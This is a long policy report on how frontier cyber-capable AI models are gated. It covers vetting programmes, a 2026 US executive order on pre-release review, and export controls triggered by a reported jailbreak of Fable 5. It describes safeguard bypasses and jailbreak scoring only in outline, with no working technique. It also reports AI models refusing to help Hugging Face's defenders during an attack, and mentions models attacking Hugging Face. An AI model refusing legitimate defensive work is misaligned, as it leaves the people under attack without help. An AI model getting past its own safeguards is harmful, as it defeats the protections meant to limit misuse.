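Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would work on many different requests, and found none. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks ruling out such jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them.

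In June, someone reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the US government and Amazon, and found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that finding is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

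A dishonest member of a vetted programme has much less need for a jailbreak. The Chinese state-sponsored group that misused Claude in 2025 told the model that it worked for a security firm. Under the new rules, it would have to give Anthropic evidence of that firm. To get Red Team Access, a small testing company without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. A criminal gang would struggle to produce all this, but an intelligence service that planned ahead probably could.

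Security keys stop a thief who has stolen only a password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* points out that the key also makes it much harder to copy a login from one device to another. But it doesn't stop an approved user from taking requests from a friend, or an employee from turning against the company. In those cases the developer has to rely on its contract and on spotting unusual activity. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

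Developers also have to trust that their customers are secure. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to many of their own security controls, and a company can do so honestly and still be wrong. *The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) argues that a vendor's decision to admit a business doesn't show that the business is ready to use such a model. The risk is greatest with security firms, which may have both a powerful model and access to their clients' networks.

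There is little evidence yet of how often accounts are stolen, resold or abused, and neither company appears to publish a rate. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in its review of cases up to August, but it didn't open Mythos to general applications until October. The good record therefore comes mostly from a period when Anthropic had chosen Mythos's users itself.

Cases where legitimate defenders were refused help are easier to find. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's defenders asked Anthropic's models for help, and the models refused. Hugging Face had to use an open-source Chinese model instead, Forlini reports. A defender under attack can't wait two days for a decision on an application, let alone two weeks, so vetting is useful mainly to organisations that apply before they need access.

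The filters can also interrupt people who aren't doing security work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop unrelated tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Anthropic hasn't published a false-alarm rate for Fable's cyber filter, but its billing rules suggest that false alarms may be more common there than in its biology filter. Anthropic charges for some requests that the biology filter blocks before the model has answered, because it considers false alarms rare there, but it doesn't charge for the equivalent cyber requests.

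Identity checks also go wrong. OpenAI apologised after a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some Daybreak Blue members, who had to apply again. One of them wrote on OpenAI's forum that he had been a member for more than a month, reapplied as instructed and was told he was ineligible (*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*). In another post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had rejected him although Anthropic had accepted him at once. These are only two people's accounts, but OpenAI confirms that its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision. A company that decides who may use its product to defend themselves ought to offer a proper appeal.

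### Which defenders come first

The first Glasswing partners included several of the richest companies in the world, which already had large security teams. Small utilities and volunteer maintainers, who had the least protection, got nothing directly for at least two months. Gottheimer's complaint about secrecy was partly about this disparity.

One argument for giving big firms access first is that a water utility may gain more from Microsoft's patches for Windows than from the model itself, provided it can install them. But Microsoft can't fix a reused password or an insecure connection between a utility's office network and its pump controls.

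Both companies have since tried to reach smaller defenders. On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others with little money for security. It began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies with cyber defence. The following week it said it would approve every verified US government body, including local and tribal governments, for Daybreak Blue at half price (OpenAI). Many American waterworks belong to local governments, so this offer could matter more to them than the $1 billion commitment.

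Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the billion dollars is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants customers to use the credit within six months. The offer is less generous than it sounds, because the credit costs OpenAI less than its face value and may win it long-term customers. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns applicants that they may receive neither funding nor access. Still, there is some evidence that such help is useful. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. OpenAI says that teams used it to find and fix flaws while the water kept running.

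Anthropic's Defense Access may be more useful to open-source maintainers, who can apply as individuals and use Mythos on an ordinary paid plan. But both programmes are still small compared with the need. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

Many of these defenders now lack people to do the work more than they lack access. A waterworks with no security staff has nobody to read a list of flaws, and the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down were already receiving more reports than they could handle. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, also pays in credits. Credits can help, because Mythos can draft patches as well as find flaws, but they don't pay a volunteer to check a patch before millions of machines install it.

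## How the US government reviews models before release

Since June 2026 the US government has also influenced who gets the most capable models and when. Its formal role is modest. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to show officials their models early. But later that month OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol at officials' request, and critics argued that the United States now had a licensing system that Congress had never voted for.

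### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The government was already testing frontier models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the Commerce Department, had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order gave the most important decisions in the new process to a national security agency.

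The Federal Register text requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows a great deal about cyber attack and defence. The definition considers only cyber ability, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous solely because of what it knew about pathogens.

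Developers that join the voluntary framework can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get a model before the public does. The developer and the government select these partners together.

The order counts the 30 days up to the model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. It doesn't limit how long partners may then have the model to themselves. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September and the government used the full period, partners would get it on 1 October. The public might get it the next day or months later.

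The order also addresses the growing backlog of unpatched flaws by giving the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real and decide which patches should come first. This could help the overloaded maintainers of open-source software, who may otherwise receive reports of the same flaw from several companies.

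Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. As is standard for executive orders, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer couldn't sue based on the clause alone if officials ignored it.

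### Why 90 days became 30

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May at an event with technology executives, but cancelled at the last minute. According to Newsday, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". NOTUS reported that the White House pulled the draft after David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, raised concerns about its effect on the industry. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also mentions industry complaints of overregulation.

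The companies had good commercial reasons to object to a 90-day wait. Mythos Preview led its rivals for less than five months, so the wait could take up more than half the time a model is the best available. Some industry officials had asked for 14 days, according to a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR.

The signed text was otherwise nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win" for the industry. But he thought Sacks had lost the larger argument, and that companies still had reason to fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

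### GPT-5.6 Sol under review

The US government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before it had finished designing its review framework, which was due on 1 August. In June, OpenAI told officials what the model could do and how the company planned to launch it. At their request, OpenAI began on 26 June with a limited preview for about 20 customers, whom it didn't name. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on".

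Accounts differ on whether the government approved the customers or was only told who they were. Approval would give it much more power, because it could remove names from the list. AsiaOne reported that the model was open only to customers the administration had approved. In a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

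OpenAI cooperated but did not want to set a precedent. It objected to the process as a "long-term default", called the preview a temporary step, and expected wider availability within weeks. It also said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, presumably the Critical one. OpenAI did give its own reason for phasing the release, that customers might combine the model with other tools in ways it couldn't foresee. But Altman's message suggests OpenAI would have opened access at once if officials hadn't intervened.

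On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", 12 days after the preview began and well within the order's 30-day period. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that nobody had defined when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension or what would happen when they ended.

Officials had not published the criteria they used, so outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol had passed a test or officials had just become more comfortable with it. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based" and blamed the government for not hiring the experts it needed, PYMNTS reported. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were deciding "who's in and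 who's out".

It is also hard to learn what government testers found in other models. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

### The framework nobody has published

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

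The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, reviewed the framework at a closed meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director. Most of what the public knows comes from people who were there. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives these details:

- The framework covers only closed models. Officials told the companies that they would not seek voluntary tests of open-weight models for the time being.
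- The White House would share the details only with the companies at the meeting.
- Participants were still discussing whether to meet again, so the text may not have been completely final.
- The White House had put no single official in charge. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary shared the lead.

The exemption for open-weight models is odd on safety grounds, since review before release matters most when the developer can't recall the model afterwards. The exemption may have more to do with politics. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia consider open models good for competition and defence, and had campaigned against early limits on them. However, nobody has shown that this is why officials exempted them.

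The NSA may want to see more models than the order's definition covers. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the tests (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August discussions, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). This gives the large companies an advantage, because a startup can't prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't seen. In September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, partly for this reason (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the liberal Center for American Progress.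 They also argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes laws on the same subject.

Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards the administration uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

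The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and on 13 October, according to Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Conner couldn't establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The administration also added a separate scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The one-page document is named after the term that Trump now wants the government to use for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it asks for four levels of checks on each company, including outside evaluators and independent supervision by a board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will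 enforce it. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

A few days later the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. By mid-October the task force had begun work, with a 120-day deadline in February 2027, and had told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It isn't clear how the accord and the task force fit with the unpublished framework. A developer could now be dealing with NSA testers, outside evaluators and an industry standards body, though no law requires it to.

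### The argument that this is licensing

On the day of the GPT-5.6 Sol preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had made the same argument when Trump signed the order, before there was much evidence for it. Ten days before the preview, the Brennan Center (2026) had suggested that the government's move against Fable 5 might show how its oversight would work in practice.

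The Center for American Progress gives the fullest version of the argument. The order promised no licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which led the company to take two models offline. Two weeks after that, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI agreed, then launched the model broadly once officials approved. No single step created a licensing system, but a company that had seen what happened to Anthropic could reasonably conclude that refusing a request was dangerous.

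Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has a similar view. According to 高, she calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system" and thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main worry is favouritism. If the criteria are secret, officials could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. They could also delay one company's model while letting a competitor's through. Both cases are hypothetical, and the Center has long opposed Trump, but its argument doesn't depend on who is president.

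### The administration's position

The White House has consistently called the scheme voluntary. In September the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On this view, OpenAI agreed to a reasonable request about a powerful new model, waited less than two weeks and launched it. Sacks, whose concerns had helped stop the May draft, said in June that there was "some truth" to Anthropic's warnings about Mythos.

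The government also has good reasons to keep parts of the review secret. If developers knew the questions in the NSA's benchmark, they could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean little. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests models on flaws that were already public. A benchmark might also contain unpatched flaws, and publishing those would help attackers. Even the coalition that wants the framework published accepts that the government may have to withhold some of it.

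None of this explains why the government would hide how long a review can last or how it chooses trusted partners. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths at which its rules applied but kept its assessment methods classified, so companies could work out their obligations without learning how the NSA broke codes. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same point about banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

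### Does the licensing claim hold up?

Under a licensing system, the law normally requires permission and punishes anyone who goes ahead without it. Such systems also tend to have published standards and a right of appeal. The table compares a typical licensing system with the order and with what happened to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Feature of a licence | In the order | In the GPT-5.6 Sol review |
|---|---|---|
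| A law requires permission | No | No |
| The developer waits for officials | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Yes, for 12 days |
| Refusal brings a penalty | No | None announced, but the government had just acted against Anthropic |
| The government publishes its standards | No, the benchmark is classified | No |
| The developer can appeal | No procedure | No known procedure |

OpenAI had some of the burdens of licensing without the usual protections. In that respect the process was worse for the company than formal licensing, under which it would at least have known what standard to meet.

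The legal objection to the claim is that a president can't create a licensing system alone. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a permit requirement that had no basis in statute. De Mooy agrees that the government can't compel companies to hand over their models under the order, although it might try to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. These legal limits offer companies little protection against a short delay. A court case would probably have lasted longer than OpenAI's 12-day wait, and the company would have been suing officials whose goodwill it needed for its next launch.

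The Center for American Progress's claim that the June export controls contradict the order is overstated. Section 3 only rules out turning the new framework into a licence, and the Commerce Department imposed the controls under a separate power that the order had left intact. A company that took "voluntary" to mean the government wouldn't interfere with a release was assuming more than the order promised.

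Less evidence supports the claim after July. OpenAI told the administration in August that it was slowing work on GPT-6 Astra, rated the model Critical on 1 September and released it to the public two days later. A strict licensing system would probably have delayed the first model with that rating, but there is no public sign that the government did so. Officials may have tested Astra for weeks beforehand and approved it privately, or they may not have objected to the version with most of its cyber ability blocked.

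The licensing claim fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether it also describes a permanent system depends on how officials have used the framework since August. They haven't released the figures that would settle this, such as how many models they have reviewed and how many they have delayed.

### Gatekeeper and customer

The government also buys AI from the companies whose models it reviews. A regulator that is also a large customer can punish a company by delaying its products or by refusing to buy them. It may also go easy on a supplier it depends on.

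Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government over supplying AI to the Pentagon. In February 2026 the two were negotiating a contract covering classified systems, and the talks broke down. The Defense Department then moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers considered a danger to the systems that rely on them. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), published on 20 March, dates the designation to only weeks earlier. The administration was still defending the designation in federal court that summer, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

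The same department has a central role in reviewing models. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Under the order, the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered and may consult other representatives of the department first. If the director ruled against Anthropic, the company couldn't check whether the decision was about its model or its contract, because the benchmark is classified.

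There is no public proof that the contract dispute influenced the June export controls. Some evidence suggests it did not, since the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected defenders on the same day that OpenAI began its limited preview. But the two disputes overlapped, and some of Trump's allies openly blamed Amodei for the need for closer scrutiny, so even a fair decision would have looked suspicious.

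The NSA has a further conflict of interest. Part of its job is to break into foreign computer systems, so it can benefit from flaws that stay unpatched and from models that are good at finding them. The order requires protections on the use and disclosure of the models that developers hand over, but the details are presumably in the unpublished framework. The conflict also matters for the clearinghouse, which the Treasury leads in consultation with the NSA. Companies that report flaws through it will want to know that the NSA can't delay a patch for its own purposes.

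### Proposed repairs

Some members of Congress want to replace the arrangement with a law, but critics have also suggested changes that would fit within the order.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider would catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and don't rely on money from developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use.

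The centres would be well placed to find flawed tests or misread results. They would be less help against political pressure because they work under contract to the Defense Department. They would also add time and cost to the review, although the Federation of American Scientists thinks both are manageable.

Its other proposal deals more directly with favouritism. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that none of the selection criteria were public. With public criteria, a rural water association could find out whether it qualified, and officials would have to explain why they had accepted one organisation and refused a similar one.

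De Mooy goes further, proposing that developers be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. One public measure is the amount of computing used in training, for which an earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations. She considers such a threshold useful for choosing which models to examine but a poor measure of danger, because a developer can greatly increase a model's capabilities with cheap additional training.

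She would also have the government give written reasons for each decision, let developers appeal to another authority, and publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the time for a review ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials named a legal power that allowed them to stop it.

The deadline would probably make the most difference, because officials would have to justify a delay rather than developers having to ask for one to end. It would also be the riskiest change. If the reviewers had too few experts, as Khan complained in June, a dangerous model could reach the public before testing was finished.

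## How export controls took two models offline in June 2026

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol because officials asked it to. Two weeks earlier, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which was already on sale, and Anthropic had argued with them. Within hours, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to bar foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The government had never before used these controls to limit access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

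### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic went further and said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

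Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, but Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when officials asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

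The immediate cause was that researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

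Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official said officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. customers had lost access to both models.

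Talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

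In a letter on 12 June, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he did not give his evidence. Officials told reporters more. One said that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, and that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

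Anthropic thought there was little to fix. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and repair the flaws in it, which were minor and already known. The statement omitted that the model had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June.

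Even so, Anthropic later found that weaker models could reproduce the exploit, which supported its main point. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so Chinese military intelligence probably had access to this particular ability even without Fable 5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

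The government can fairly reply that only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. An official who learned that someone had bypassed those safeguards within days of the launch couldn't know at once how serious the bypass was. That uncertainty could justify a short pause while experts checked, but it doesn't explain why officials would withhold the details from the company they wanted to fix the problem.

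In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. But the policy analyst Dean Ball had written in June that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the episode, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. CAISI did test Fable 5's safeguards at some point before the model returned, but it is unclear whether it had assessed the bypass before Lutnick sent his letter.

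### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass at first, but security experts said no developer knew how to build them. Anthropic instead delivered a new classifier trained to catch the technique Amazon had found. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong.

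The 99% figure applies only to one known technique, and someone may find another. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained days after the return that Fable 5 had got worse. More frequent switching to a weaker model may be part of the reason.

The government probably gained more from Anthropic's other promises. The company agreed to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, supply computing power for the testers' research and report significant jailbreaks quickly. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He didn't say that the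 government had finished securing its own systems, which an official had earlier given as the condition for the models' return.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. Reviewers would assess how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. A shared scale might keep the two sides in the next dispute from describing the same report in incompatible ways, but only if officials accept scores from companies that sell models.

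### The legal tool

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sends privately to notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that new regulations usually need. The Bureau had regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but never to cover every foreigner (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026)).

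An ordinary export sends or takes something out of the United States. A deemed export happens inside the country, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to a French engineer in Texas who is not a permanent US resident, it has legally exported them to France. Lutnick's order covered both kinds of export, as well as transfers between and within foreign countries.

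He cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is a poor fit for a worldwide ban, which also covers a Canadian programmer or a German student. The Bureau's published text also requires licence applicants to include everything they know about the military intelligence users involved, and for most of Fable 5's users Anthropic would have had nothing to report.

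The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits a sudden order better because it expressly allows interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required for export". But in the text published by GovInfo, this power applies to technology that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment.

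On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's process and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. They also asked what would persuade him to lift the order. Commerce could argue that interim controls are useful only if it can impose them without waiting for a long public process to end. Kessler later confirmed that the decision had not gone through an interagency review, and said that letters imposing such controls don't require one.

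### Why the order shut out everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could block connections from some countries, but a user's location doesn't establish citizenship, and the order also covered foreigners in the United States. To keep serving these users, Anthropic would have needed licences covering all of them, as Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, so the company couldn't safely keep the service running while it determined users' nationalities.

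Checking customers' passports wouldn't have been enough either, because many businesses build models into their own products, and a request may come from an American company's software on behalf of an employee in India. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company could break the rule without anyone opening Claude if one of its automated systems sent a foreign employee's request to the model.

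Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, but its American partners also employed foreigners. On 26 June Lutnick exempted the approved organisations and their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, whom the first letter had barred from using the models they worked on (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The wording of the exemptions suggests that Commerce could have avoided much of the disruption at American companies and agencies if it had spent longer on the first order.

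### Is a model's answer an export?

When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only text goes to France. The whole order is lawful only if that exchange counts as exporting the model, and if the same exchange counts as a "release" of technology when that person is visiting Texas. Whether it counts as either depends on what the user receives.

| Item | Does a Fable 5 user receive it? | Position under export rules before June 2026 |
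|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Probably technology, but not on the control list |
| Source code | No | Releasing controlled code to a foreigner in the US is a deemed export |
| Use of software over the internet | Yes | Not an export, in the Bureau's published opinions |
| An individual answer | Yes | Possibly controlled, depending on its content |

The government's case is strongest for the weights, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule. Customers never receive the weights, so an export control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that these employees include some of the researchers the company might need to fix the jailbreak.

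Users don't receive the model's source code either, but Commerce might argue that they can get something nearly as valuable through distillation. In distillation, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself strengthened this argument. According to thezvi, it accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude.

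Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with great effort. Treating the possibility of distillation more strictly would be odd. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it is a better reason to block suspicious accounts than to ban foreigners from asking any.

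Commerce's own past statements are the biggest obstacle to its position. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau held that customers who use software over the internet, without receiving the technology or source code, do not receive an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied on these opinions ever since and that the Bureau still has them on its website. In 2016 the Bureau added that potential access to technology is not a release.

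The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreign use of controlled technology over the internet. The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked the power to control such use, although legislatures sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

The government has a stronger argument about individual answers. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, regardless of who or what wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a design for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. On this view, the developer is the exporter because it decides who can use the model, and it may be liable even when a user gets the information through a jailbreak.

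The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled military data under separate State Department rules. Published information is exempt from those rules, but an answer does not count as published just because the public can use the model, since each answer goes to one person.

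If this is right, Anthropic might break the law when Fable 5 gives a foreign spy certain help with a cyberattack, but not when it translates a recipe for a foreign cook. The argument supports controls on particular answers, but Lutnick restricted the whole model without identifying any controlled item that its answers would help someone make or use. Commerce could still defend a complete ban as a precaution if Fable 5's safeguards didn't work, but the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

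Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". They disagree partly because Rozenshtein wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. Based on the letter's text, Commerce seems to have a good claim to control the weights, a reasonable claim to control some answers, and a weak claim to control all foreign use of a model. A court might also consider whether the order restricted speech, since judges have protected published computer code under the First Amendment.

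### The lawsuit

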